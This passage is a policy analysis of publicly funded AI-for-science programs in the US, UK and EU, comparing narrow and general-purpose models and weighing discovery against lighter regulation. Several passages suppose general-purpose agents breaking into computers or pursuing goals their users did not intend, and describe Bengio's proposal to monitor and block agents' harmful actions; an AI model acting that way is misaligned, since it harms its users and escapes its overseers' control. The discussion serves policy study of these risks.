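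The largest part of the plan, building seven gigafactories, has stalled because member states disagree about competitiveness spending in the next EU budget, Stanciuc (2026) reported in November in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit*. The Commission had intended to secure researchers' access by the end of 2025. Until the gigafactories are built, the €600 million cannot buy scientists any time on them, and RAISE will depend on the AI Factories.

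### Science, competitiveness and sovereignty

Whether discovery is the main argument for RAISE depends on which document one reads.

| Document | Weight of the science rationale | Other main arguments |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE and euRobotics' moonshot, 2023 | Illustrative | Independence from foreign companies, and trustworthy AI |
| Von der Leyen's guidelines, 2024 | Illustrative at most | Productivity and leadership in AI |
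| Strategy for AI in Science, 2025 | Lead | Competitiveness and sovereignty |
| "Science for AI" call, 2026 | Supporting | Sovereignty and leadership in AI research |

Helping science is the strategy's main rationale, because networks for materials research and automated laboratories would be pointless if AI did not help scientists. The call for the second pillar opens with the claim that Europe needs "technological sovereignty" in AI, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. A government could fund a network of AI laboratories for that reason alone, even if AI did not help scientists.

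Even in the strategy, the Commission often presents discovery as a means to an economic end. It writes that Europe needs a common approach to strengthen its economic position. It compares the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity, under 5%, with 75% for the United States and 15% for China, and notes that Europe led in scientific publications using AI until 2017. These figures show that Europe has fallen behind, but not that more AI would improve its science. The evidence that AI improves science comes from examples such as AlphaFold, which the Commission credits partly to data from a European laboratory.

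The three aims can also conflict. Discoveries usually spread fastest when scientists share data and models openly, and the Commission says all scientists should be able to build on the results of RAISE. Sovereignty is a reason to hold some results back. The "Science for AI" call lets the Commission object, for up to four years after the project ends, if the consortium wants to transfer ownership of its results or license them exclusively.

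The pledges of free models or computing time from Google DeepMind and Nvidia raise a similar difficulty. They could speed up research immediately, but laboratories that build their work around them may find it hard to switch suppliers. The Commission's own strategy warns that researchers who lack public computers become dependent on private providers. The Commission should accept nearly every useful offer if discovery is its only aim, but to protect independence as well, it needs to make sure that researchers can move their data and methods elsewhere when a pledge runs out.

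## Does the money buy narrow scientific tools or general-purpose AI?

Most public grants for AI in science pay for work on a particular scientific problem. General-purpose models reach the same scientists mainly through agreements with the companies that make them. The two kinds of AI raise different concerns, so the science rationale supports different policies depending on which kind a government is buying.

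One Genesis project, led by Rice University, will use AI to predict how changing a single amino acid affects what a protein does. The main danger of such a model is that someone with enough biological skill could use it to make something harmful, since it cannot write malware or carry out a plan itself. A general-purpose agent can help with the same biology, and it can also break into computers, act on a mistake before anyone notices, or pursue a goal its users did not intend.

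If narrow models produce most of the discoveries, governments can fund them with fairly few precautions, and the success of these models is no reason to be lenient with chatbot developers. If general-purpose agents produce most of the discoveries, the science rationale supports spending on frontier AI, but managing the safety of that AI becomes part of running a science program.

Breadth is only half of the distinction. A system can cover one field or many, and it can either give answers or take actions.

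| | Gives answers or predictions | Takes actions |
|---|---|---|
| One field | AlphaFold | The robot chemist in Liverpool |
| Many fields | A chatbot without access to other software | A software agent such as Claude Code |

The greatest concerns about loss of control apply to systems that cover many fields and also take actions.

### "Super Intelligence" in a grant announcement

The DOE's label for its October 2026 awards doesn't distinguish between these systems. On September 29 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reported that the new term covers exactly what US law already defines as AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

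The DOE announced its awards nine days after the order. The research had not changed, but the award descriptions mostly use the new term, while several project titles still contain "AI". The same project can therefore have an "AI-enabled" title and a description that refers to SI.

AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds people in almost every field. Anyone who reads the announcement with that meaning in mind will think the DOE is paying universities to build one. The opposite confusion, taking the term to mean a narrow tool, could do more harm. If a tool for designing enzymes counts as super intelligence, officials will need another term for a system that outperforms people at nearly everything.

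### Sorting the Phase II projects

The Department of Energy gave a one-sentence description of each of its 12 new Phase II projects, which are the larger and longer Genesis awards. The table sorts nine of them by what the teams plan to make. A simulation aid is AI that makes a simulation faster or more useful. One example is a digital twin, a computer model of a particular machine that engineers can test in place of the machine.

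| Lead institution | Planned work | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | Tools to predict and design working enzymes | Narrow model |
| University of California San Diego | A larger database of RNA structures for training models | Narrow model |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | A digital twin of its fusion demonstration device, SPARC | Simulation aid |
| MIT | Faster supercomputer calculations in particle physics | Simulation aid |
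| University of California Irvine | A "multi-agent" expert for managing underground heat reservoirs | Agents |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | A platform that designs particle accelerators and runs them autonomously | Probably agents |
| Fermilab | Rapid design of microchips for extreme conditions | Too little detail |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Better processes for extracting rare-earth elements | Too little detail |
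| Harvard University | Error correction for scientific quantum computing | Too little detail |

Of the nine projects counted, two are narrow models, two are simulation aids, two are systems that use agents, and three cannot be classified. The count is a sample of the round because it is missing three of the 12 projects.

Some of the six placed projects are also uncertain. The RNA project will mainly produce data, which either a narrow model or a general-purpose one could learn from. The accelerator platform might run on specialised control software without a language model, much as DeepMind's plasma controller does. The Fermilab team might use a general-purpose model to write chip designs, or a program that can only optimise circuits. The project's one-sentence description fits both. None of the nine descriptions includes the name of the AI model that a team will build on, which is the detail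 an outsider would most need.

The number of projects is also a poor measure of how the money is divided. According to Penn State, the first Phase II award went to Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory. Prometheus appears to be the $60 million nuclear energy project that the DOE announced in July, and its funding alone would equal more than a third of the October round's total.

A longer list shows a similar pattern. Berkeley Lab is a partner on 39 Genesis projects that other institutions lead, including four of those in the table. Agents appear in six of the 39 titles, digital twins in six and foundation models in three. The other 24 typically describe "AI-driven" or "AI-enabled" work on a problem such as mapping minerals or controlling an accelerator. Titles are a poor guide to methods, and researchers have a reason to use fashionable terms. For example, Sandia National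 Laboratories' *Sandia selected to lead six Genesis Mission projects, partner on 17 others* lists "Agent Bayes", a project whose full title also calls it a foundation model.

Even so, nearly every title names a scientific or engineering problem, and none mentions building a new general-purpose model. The agents in these titles are built for specific tasks, such as designing fusion experiments or modelling groundwater, but they may run on general-purpose models. The Department of Energy gives its award winners access to frameworks for building agents, and to advanced models and software from its industry partners. A team training a narrow enzyme model can use a general-purpose one to write its code and search the literature. Sorting projects by what they produce therefore understates how much general-purpose AI they use.

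### What the companies supply and receive

The Genesis plan included companies from the start. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump directed the government to work with technology companies and universities to turn federal data into discoveries. The order calls for both "domain-specific" foundation models and AI agents, but doesn't specify whether the agents should run on public or commercial models.

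In December 2025 the DOE signed memorandums of understanding with 24 organisations. *The $293 Million Bet That AI Can Crack America's Hardest Science Problems* (Almeida, 2026) lists among them the frontier developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and companies that rent out computing power, such as CoreWeave and Oracle. By the end of March, 51 organisations had signed collaboration agreements, according to another article by Almeida (2026).

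Google's contribution involves both general-purpose and narrow AI. Google DeepMind offered scientists at all 17 national laboratories its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose hypotheses and run on the general-purpose model Gemini. It also planned to add AlphaGenome, a narrow model that predicts the effects of changes in DNA.

The companies have pledged $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to models, which is more than eight times the $293 million for research grants in the DOE's main call for projects. This comparison overstates the companies' contribution, because giving away access to an existing model costs much less than its list price. Some of the computing will also go into training narrow models. But a scientist who joins the mission will probably find it easier to get access to a general-purpose model than to get a grant.

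A memorandum of understanding usually involves no payment, so the companies' rewards are less direct:

- Expert users will try their models on hard problems and report where they fail.
- Laboratories that build their methods around one company's model may later pay for it.
- Companies can share in discoveries, since the order tells the DOE to set rules on who owns and licenses inventions, including those from experiments that AI directs.
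- They can point to public science when they argue for their products, or against regulation.

Some companies also take part as researchers: 157 of them participate in the projects that the DOE chose in July.

None of this is improper, and scientists would be worse off if the government barred them from using the best available models. Whether the agreements serve the public depends on their terms, such as whether a laboratory can switch suppliers, whether a company may train on unpublished data, and what happens when free access ends. The DOE could answer most of these questions by publishing the agreements in full.

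### Britain pays for narrow models and negotiates access to general ones

British ministers drew the distinction more clearly than American officials. In the summer of 2025, the Sovereign AI unit offered computing time to teams training "state-of-the-art narrow models". The UK government says this call supported the materials model MACE and Nightingale AI, a foundation model for health that researchers at Imperial College London are developing.

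In the same strategy, the government is more ambitious about general-purpose tools, because ministers believe the companies developing them are changing how discoveries are made. They cite Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and FutureHouse (with its offshoot Edison Scientific), which together raised almost $1 billion to automate research. That is several times the strategy's budget of up to £137 million, which helps explain why the government did not propose to build a rival.

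Instead, officials planned to explore "access-models", meaning terms on which British researchers could use general-purpose tools safely and openly. They also planned to work on a framework for safely using systems that aim to carry out the whole research process, from hypothesis to result. They would do this with the teams behind such systems and with ARIA, the agency for high-risk research, which had invited exploratory proposals for an "AI scientist". Officials wanted the framework to cover biological security, so they recognised that such systems need precautions that a materials model does not.

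The division is imperfect. ARIA's call and the competition for autonomous laboratories both put public money into systems that act with little human direction, although a laboratory's AI may be limited to one branch of chemistry. The government has not published a breakdown of its spending on narrow and general-purpose systems.

Access to frontier models has come through separate agreements. The government signed non-binding memorandums with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. Both are mainly about public services and the wider economy, although the Anthropic one also mentions scientific breakthroughs. An agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 was more about research. The company planned to open an automated materials laboratory in Britain and promised British scientists priority access to several tools, including the AI co-scientist and AlphaGenome.

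In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million, mostly in computing and model access, which is more than the science strategy's whole budget. So, as in the United States, the government pays for specialised research and companies contribute the general-purpose AI, on terms that are only partly public.

### What RAISE funds

The EU's pilot focuses more on particular sciences. Its thematic networks and foundation-model funding are tied to fields such as materials science. It also funds laboratory automation, which can involve agents, though these usually have a limited set of experiments they can run.

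The exception is the €17 million call for research on AI itself. The call, published on the EU's research database, CORDIS, is for leading institutes to work on "fundamental AI research topics" and contribute ideas for later "moonshot" projects. It isn't limited to a scientific field or type of model, so the winners could study better general-purpose models, methods that make narrow ones more reliable, or something different from both. €17 million would not pay for training a frontier model, so the grant is more likely to produce methods that others use. Whether those methods are used in narrow or general-purpose systems will depend on who adopts them.

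### The case for general-purpose models

Supporters of general-purpose AI argue that it can help with more of a scientist's work than a narrow model can. A model that predicts protein structures speeds up only one step in a project that also involves reading papers, choosing a question, writing code, analysing results and explaining them. A general-purpose model can help with most of those other steps, and an agent can connect them.

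Google published two good examples in 2025. AlphaEvolve is an agent in which Gemini models propose changes to a computer program and an automatic test keeps the versions that work best. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than a famous method from 1969 requires. The AI co-scientist was asked how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and it proposed an explanation that a team at Imperial College London had reached after years of work but not yet published. An earlier paper by the Imperial team contained an important clue, so this result is less impressive than it first sounded. But general-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so these examples are best treated as a minimum for what such models can do now.

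Supporters can also argue that narrow models are a risky investment. A university may spend three years building a specialised system and find that, by the time it finishes, a new general-purpose model does the job better. In language processing, single models have already replaced separate programs for translation, summarising and answering questions.

The two kinds of system also work well together. A general-purpose agent can choose a protein to study, run AlphaFold to predict its shape and use the prediction to plan an experiment. A laboratory that works this way needs both narrow and general-purpose AI.

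All this is a good argument for letting scientists use general-purpose models, but a weaker one for spending public research money on developing them. Companies already invest far more in these models than any science ministry could, but they have less reason to pay for an open database of RNA structures, because competitors would benefit too. Even if general-purpose models produce the best science, a government may get more from its money by funding the data, specialised models and experiments that those models need.

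### The case for narrow or non-agentic systems

Others want public money to favour AI that is less dangerous by design. The simplest such policy is to fund narrow models, since AlphaFold showed that a system can transform a field without being able to do anything outside it. This would need no new technology and would fit most of what the DOE, the UK government and the European Commission already fund.

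Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and his colleagues made a more ambitious proposal, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence with goals and the means to act on them. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent and know about many fields, so it isn't narrow, but it would have no goals and would only explain and predict.

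The proposed system has two main parts. The first generates theories that could explain a set of observations and estimates the probability of each. The second uses those theories to answer questions. Suppose a doctor asks whether a compound will lower blood pressure. If theories with a combined probability of 30% imply that it will, and the others imply that it won't, the system should answer "30%" rather than pick the most likely theory and sound certain. By contrast, an agent with the same knowledge might be told to find a treatment, and would then choose its own steps to do so.

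Bengio and his colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to speed up research, including research on AI safety. They would also use it to check AI agents, by estimating the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Public funding would suit a project like this, because companies can more easily sell an agent that does a customer's work than a system that only answers questions.

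A non-agentic system could estimate which experiment would be most informative and leave people to decide whether to run it, but speed is one difficulty. The robot in Liverpool averaged one experiment about every 17 minutes, so a person who had to approve each of them would quickly become the slowest part of the laboratory. Approving experiments in batches would help, but it would give the machine more freedom within each batch.

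Users could also turn the system into an agent with a short program that repeatedly asks which action would best achieve a goal and then carries out the answer. The developers could block such questions or restrict access, but safety would then depend on those controls as well as on the design. And a system that answers biological questions accurately might help someone make a weapon even if it never acts by itself. Scientist AI is therefore a better response to loss of control than to misuse. A narrow model of battery materials is safer against misuse because it contains no dangerous biological knowledge.

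### What each side would need to show

Most of the evidence for general-purpose models is impressive results without a fair comparison. Supporters would need to show that a general-purpose system achieves more than specialists using a narrow model, given the same problem and budget. The cost should include computing and access at normal prices, because free access is temporary. To justify public spending on developing these models, supporters would also need to show that it produces something companies would not have built anyway.

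The Genesis Mission could supply some of this evidence cheaply. Sandia National Laboratories described the Phase I awards, the smaller nine-month projects, as a chance to test rigorously whether an AI-based approach speeds up discovery. The DOE could ask a few dozen of the teams to attempt the same problem with a specialised model, a general-purpose model that only answers questions, and an agent. If agents did much better, the DOE could measure how much performance laboratories would lose by giving them up. If the model that only answered questions did almost as well, laboratories could avoid most of the risk of autonomy with little loss of performance.

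Supporters of Scientist AI have more to prove, because they must still show that it works at a useful scale. It would have to give reliable probabilities on questions whose answers are not in its training data, and stay safe when other people connect it to their own software. Supporters of narrow models can already point to AlphaFold, but they need more successes in fields without fifty years of orderly data.

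Both groups also have to explain how a choice about research grants would reduce the danger from frontier AI, since companies will keep building agents whatever a science ministry funds. Government laboratories are valuable customers, so requiring safer designs might influence what companies offer. A more modest aim would be to keep public money from adding to the risk, which governments could do without persuading any company to change its plans.

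## Does the promise of discovery justify lighter regulation?

A government can fund AI for science without changing any rules for AI companies, as Trump did with the Genesis order. Using discovery as a reason to regulate those companies lightly takes a longer argument:

1. AI will speed up valuable discoveries.
2. Rules on AI developers will slow AI down.
3. The delay will cost lives or national leadership.
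4. The harms that the rules prevent are smaller than this cost, or governments can prevent them in other ways.

If all four premises are true, regulation should be lighter. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument bluntly in 2023, writing that any slowdown of AI would lead to deaths and that such deaths were a form of murder.

AlphaFold is good evidence for the first premise, at least in fields with enough data, so most of the dispute is about the other three. The second premise supports the argument only if a rule slows the AI that makes discoveries, not just AI in general. The third combines two worries. National leadership is a separate argument from the science rationale, because a government that wants to stay ahead of China might prefer light rules even if AI never discovered anything.

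### What officials have said

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance came close to arguing that the promise of discovery justifies lighter regulation. He warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). He said AI would have "countless revolutionary applications", and Reuters quoted him listing economic innovation, jobs, national security, health care and free expression. *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (lmmx, 2025), a fuller text posted online, includes his hope that AI will help doctors treat diseases. Vance linked AI's benefits directly to light regulation, but his list did not include scientific discovery.

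He also offered some evidence for the second premise. In a passage quoted by VOA, the US government broadcaster, he credited America's "open regulatory environment" with encouraging huge investments in research and development. That environment may partly explain America's success, but the country also has deep capital markets, leading universities and the main designers of AI chips, so its success doesn't show how much the rules mattered.

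The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its three signatories, including Kratsios, promise that AI will help Americans discover new materials, make new drugs and find new ways to harness energy. Two paragraphs later they call for the removal of "unnecessary regulatory barriers" so that the country can innovate faster than its competitors. The chapter on red tape also opens with the goal of global leadership. The plan's opening quotation from Trump comes closest to linking discovery with deregulation, but it moves from a "new frontier of scientific discovery" to technological dominance, and only then to a call to harness American innovation.

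The plan's separate chapter on science, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommends automated laboratories, new kinds of research organisation and better datasets, but not lighter rules. It also says that AI predictions are of little use unless scientists can run more experiments. If so, deregulating AI developers would leave a major obstacle to discovery in place. The plan's case for deregulation uses science only as an illustration and would be just as strong without it.

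#### The campaign against state AI laws

The campaign to override state AI laws began before the Action Plan. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that provision. The Action Plan then proposed steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. In *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Andrews described this as another attempt to stop states from regulating AI. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the plan's key items were only proposals and were limited to the federal government's own tools.

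In December 2025, 17 days after the Genesis order, Trump signed an order that the technology industry had been expecting. It created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order states that companies struggle to comply with 50 different sets of rules, that some states make them build ideological bias into their models, and that some states regulate beyond their own borders. Its broader justification is a race with foreign adversaries. It does not cite scientific discovery as a reason, although Trump had recently promised a new age of discovery.

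#### Britain and the EU

In Britain, the King's Speech of July 2024 promised requirements for companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but ministers postponed the bill. In 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Press reports suggested that ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration and keep Britain attractive to AI companies. These reasons concern timing, diplomacy and investment rather than scientific discovery. Matt Clifford's Action Plan praised both AlphaFold and Britain's "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, but he valued that approach mainly for its economic benefits. He also wrote that well-designed rules can speed up the development and adoption of AI, which is close to the opposite of the second premise.

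The European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU technology law, in November 2025. One part postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, by 12 to 16 months. The Commission argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said that rigid rules were holding back companies, especially start-ups and small businesses.

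Another part of the package did connect science with lighter rules. The Commission proposed making it easier for researchers to reuse personal data and clarifying what counts as scientific research under data protection law. This argument is much more specific, because medical researchers often need patient records that legal uncertainty can keep them from using.

| Text | Main reason for lighter rules | Link to scientific discovery |
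|---|---|---|
| Vance's speech, February 2025 | Restricting AI would forfeit its benefits | Close: he names health care but not science |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Global leadership | The two appear together |
| US order on state laws, December 2025 | Foreign rivals and inconsistent state rules | None |
| UK ministers on the frontier AI bill | A broader bill and, reportedly, investment and US relations | None |
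| Digital Omnibus, AI Act changes | Missing standards and costs to business | None |
| Digital Omnibus, data protection changes | Legal uncertainty for people who use data | Direct for the research provisions |

Officials have therefore used the argument from discovery much less than its prominence in public debate might suggest. They promise both discoveries and lighter rules, but usually justify the lighter rules by citing leadership or growth. The argument could still be right, which makes it worth testing against an actual scientific model.

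### Would the rules have slowed down Evo 2?

Evo 2 is a foundation model for biology that is large by scientific standards. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, built it with Stanford University, Nvidia and others, as Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The model learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as the model behind a chatbot learns to predict the next piece of text. It can estimate whether a mutation is likely to be harmful, including mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer, and generate new DNA sequences the length of a small bacterium's genome.

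Several AI laws apply only above a certain amount of training compute. Researchers can estimate this amount from two numbers: how many parameters (adjustable values) a model has, and how many tokens (small units of data) it processes in training. A model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction from each token, and about four more to work out how to correct its parameters. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA:

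6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The journal version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), rounds the data to 9 trillion letters, which barely changes the result. The formula is only approximate for Evo 2, which is designed differently from most language models and handles unusually long sequences. But the true figure would have to be more than four times the estimate for the model to cross the EU's threshold.

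| Rule | Threshold in operations | Evo 2's position |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | About 45 times below |
| EU AI Act, extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models | 10²⁵ | About 4.5 times below |
| Biden's 2023 order, models in general | 10²⁶ | About 45 times below |
| Biden's 2023 order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | About 22 times above |

The developers also trained a smaller version of Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters, on 2.4 trillion tokens. Training took about 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of California's threshold. Many scientific models are smaller still, so these laws don't apply to most of them.

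Evo 2 falls only a little below the EU's threshold. Increasing its parameters and data by the same proportion, to about 85 billion parameters and 20 trillion letters, would bring it to 10²⁵ operations. But the larger model would not automatically come under the rules, because the threshold applies to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines identify these mainly by their ability to produce text, speech, images or video, and Evo 2 produces DNA.

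The AI Act also exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university could therefore train an even larger Evo for its own biologists without taking on the Act's duties. A company that sells a general-purpose model to both banks and biologists would not qualify, because research is not the model's only purpose. A separate provision exempts research on AI products before they go on sale, but not tests in real-world conditions.

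#### A rule that would have reached it

The last row of the table shows that lawmakers can regulate scientific models when they want to. Biden's order set a lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025). It required developers of models above its thresholds to tell the government about their training plans, safety tests and security. Evo 2's developers released their preprint in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. Complying would have taken some extra work, but it would not have stopped them from training or publishing the model.

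GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some biological tools could make deadlier attacks possible by advancing what experts can do, rather than by teaching novices, and that rules designed for chatbots may do little about this. The main AI laws don't delay Evo 2 because it used little compute, but that doesn't show the model is safe enough to leave out of them.

Brixi and colleagues voluntarily excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from Evo 2's training data. The model then performed poorly on human viruses but still predicted the effects of mutations in human genes well. So the safeguard did little to limit most of the model's uses, though it made Evo 2 less useful for designing vaccines against human viruses. This partly supports the fourth premise's claim that there are other ways to prevent harm, but other developers may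 not choose to take such precautions.

### Low compute no longer means a modest model

The gap between scientific models and the frontier models that lawmakers had in mind looked much narrower in December 2026 than the comparison with Evo 2 had suggested. That month, Anthropic's chief science officer published training data of a kind that AI companies rarely share, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026). Anthropic said that some of them had advanced the frontier and that many had used "considerably less", as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter on that post guessed that Anthropic's largest models still took more than 10²⁶ operations.

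Even some leading general-purpose models fall below the threshold in California's law, which makes the law look less burdensome. But it also means that the threshold doesn't separate harmless scientific tools from powerful general-purpose systems, so legislators who rely on it alone will miss some of the models they most wanted to cover.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish drew the second conclusion. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that relying on the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he believed Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

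The new threshold would still be 4.5 times the compute used to train Evo 2. But if algorithms keep improving, legislators may want to lower it further, and a compute test would eventually cover large scientific models too. Other criteria can exclude these models more effectively. SB 53 applies only to foundation models designed for general use, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A non-profit with a DNA model would meet neither condition, however much compute it used.

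### What the rules ask of general-purpose models

Opponents of regulation can reply that Evo 2 is the wrong example. Scientists increasingly rely on general-purpose models, and the state laws target the companies that make them. The US Action Plan says such models "show promise" in forming hypotheses and designing experiments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, says they support a wide range of scientific and technical tasks. On this view, anything that slows OpenAI or Anthropic also slows thousands of laboratories that will never train their own models.

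This is the best available reply, and the trend makes it stronger every year. But how much it matters depends on what the laws require.

| State law | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
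| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a licence or government approval before a company releases a model. Under SB 53, a developer can publish its report on the same day as the model. Its staff have to write the documents and watch for incidents, but leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks and test results before California required it. If compliance took a team costing $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for the smallest company covered by California's main duties, and far less for the companies whose models most scientists use.

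New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban could have delayed a useful model while lawyers argued over the word "unreasonable". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it, so opponents' reasonable concern about delay doesn't apply to the final law.

The laws could still slow companies down indirectly. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, so a company that promised a safety test may have to postpone a release until the model passes. An auditor in Illinois might find a problem that takes months to fix. In both cases, the delay would come from a problem with the model or from the company's own promises, and the laws are meant to cause some delays of this kind. The federal government's testing of models before release in 2026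 had more potential to delay releases.

Trump's complaint about inconsistent state rules also has some merit, because a company has to meet a 15-day deadline in one state and a 72-hour deadline in another. But a company can usually satisfy both by following the stricter one. If dozens of states passed conflicting laws, there would be a strong case for replacing them with a single federal standard, but that would not justify having no rules.

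Vance's concern for start-ups and graduate students does not apply here either. He warned that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors, which does happen in other industries, but these laws put their main duties on the largest companies and leave small ones mostly alone. SB 53 also started planning for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which would give researchers some of the computing power they can't afford. California's legislators saw no conflict between regulating frontier developers and helping scientists use AI.

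The second premise is therefore a weak argument against these laws. It would be a much stronger argument against a licensing system in which approval for each new model took months.

### How much would a delay cost?

The third and fourth premises require comparing the lives that faster discovery would save with the lives that rules would protect. If AI-designed treatments would eventually save 100,000 lives a year, delaying them all by a month would result in about 8,300 more deaths. Anyone who supports a rule that delays medical AI should take such deaths seriously.

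Delaying a model by a month may delay a treatment by less than a month. The whole month is lost if a laboratory can do nothing else while it waits for the model, but no time is lost if the drug would have spent that month waiting for a place in a clinical trial anyway. Most drugs spend years in trials, so the real delay is probably somewhere between the two, and often closer to zero.

A rule that delays each model's release by a fixed period does much less harm over time than one that slows AI research. If every model waits a month for a safety check while its developer works on the next one, scientists are always one month behind where they would have been. If a rule makes AI research 10% slower, they fall further behind each year, and after ten years they have lost a full year of progress.

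Now suppose a set of rules lowers the chance of an attack or accident that would kill ten million people by 0.1 percentage points. On average, the rules would save 10,000 lives, slightly more than would be lost to the month's delay. All of these figures are invented, and a small change in any of them would reverse the result. But no one can settle the question by pointing to lives saved by AI without also estimating the risk. Vance gave no estimate for either side, and the Action Plan contains none.

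An accident can also delay discoveries. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators suspended the university's gene therapy trials, public confidence fell, and the field took years to recover. An AI disaster might lead governments to impose much harsher rules in a hurry, including on harmless research. Supporters of discovery therefore have a reason to want modest safety rules early. The strength of that reason depends on whether the rules would prevent such a disaster, and nobody has shown that disclosure laws would.

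The argument from discovery works better against rules that directly affect research, such as those on patient data, clinical trials and nuclear plant licensing. Officials can identify a particular step, measure how long it takes, and ask whether a faster procedure would protect people equally well. The US Action Plan does some of this when it recommends that regulators, including the Food and Drug Administration, let companies test AI tools under supervision. It also attributes the slow adoption of AI in health care partly to complicated regulation and partly to a lack of clear standards for managing risk. The lack of standards calls for better rules, since a hospital that doesn't know which tools are safe may reasonably decide to wait.

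### China promotes AI for science and regulates AI services

American officials often justify light regulation by the need to stay ahead of China, but China has binding AI rules of its own. In August 2025 its State Council, the country's cabinet, published a policy called "AI Plus" to spread AI through the economy. Science and technology come first among the policy's six areas, ahead of industry and consumer products. The policy calls for foundation models for science, research equipment that uses AI, and better scientific datasets, much as the American, British and European programs do.

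China's rules are stricter than the three American state laws in one important respect, because the authorities can hold back a product. Since August 2023, a company that offers a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with them. Since September 2025, days after the State Council published AI Plus, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 rules exempt research institutions and companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Like the EU, China protects research by limiting whom the rules cover, without abandoning them.

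China's rules deal largely with political content and social stability, so they offer little evidence of how much it would burden companies to regulate the danger of new weapons or loss of human control. Chinese companies might also have advanced faster without these rules, and American restrictions on chip exports make it hard to isolate the effect of any domestic rule. Still, the comparison weakens the claim about national leadership. If China's companies can compete while their government decides which services may launch, requiring American companies to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents is unlikely to make them fall behind.

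## What do the science programs say and do about frontier risk?

Most AI laws don't cover scientific models, so precautions for publicly funded AI depend largely on the programs that pay for it. The Genesis order, the UK's *AI for Science Strategy* and the EU's strategy for AI in science all promise researchers more powerful AI, but none mentions the risk of losing control of it.

| Question | Genesis order | UK strategy | EU strategy |
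|---|---|---|---|
| Does it mention misuse of advanced AI? | No | Indirectly, as "biological security" | Yes, for biological models |
| Does it mention loss of human control? | No | No | No |
| Does it require safety tests of the models it funds? | No | No | No, but it plans a hub to evaluate scientific models |
| Does it fund AI safety research? | No | No | It promises some, without naming a sum |

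A count of three words shows what kind of danger each government had in mind. The count includes plurals and footnotes but excludes "cybersecurity", which appears four times in the order and once in the UK strategy.

| Text | "Safety" | "Security" | "Risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis order | 0 | 9: protecting systems and research (4), national security (3), the platform's name (2) | 2: both in "risk-based" security measures |
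| UK strategy | 2: both in a minister's job title | 5: biological security (3), food security, the energy department's name | 2: both about Britain's standing in science |
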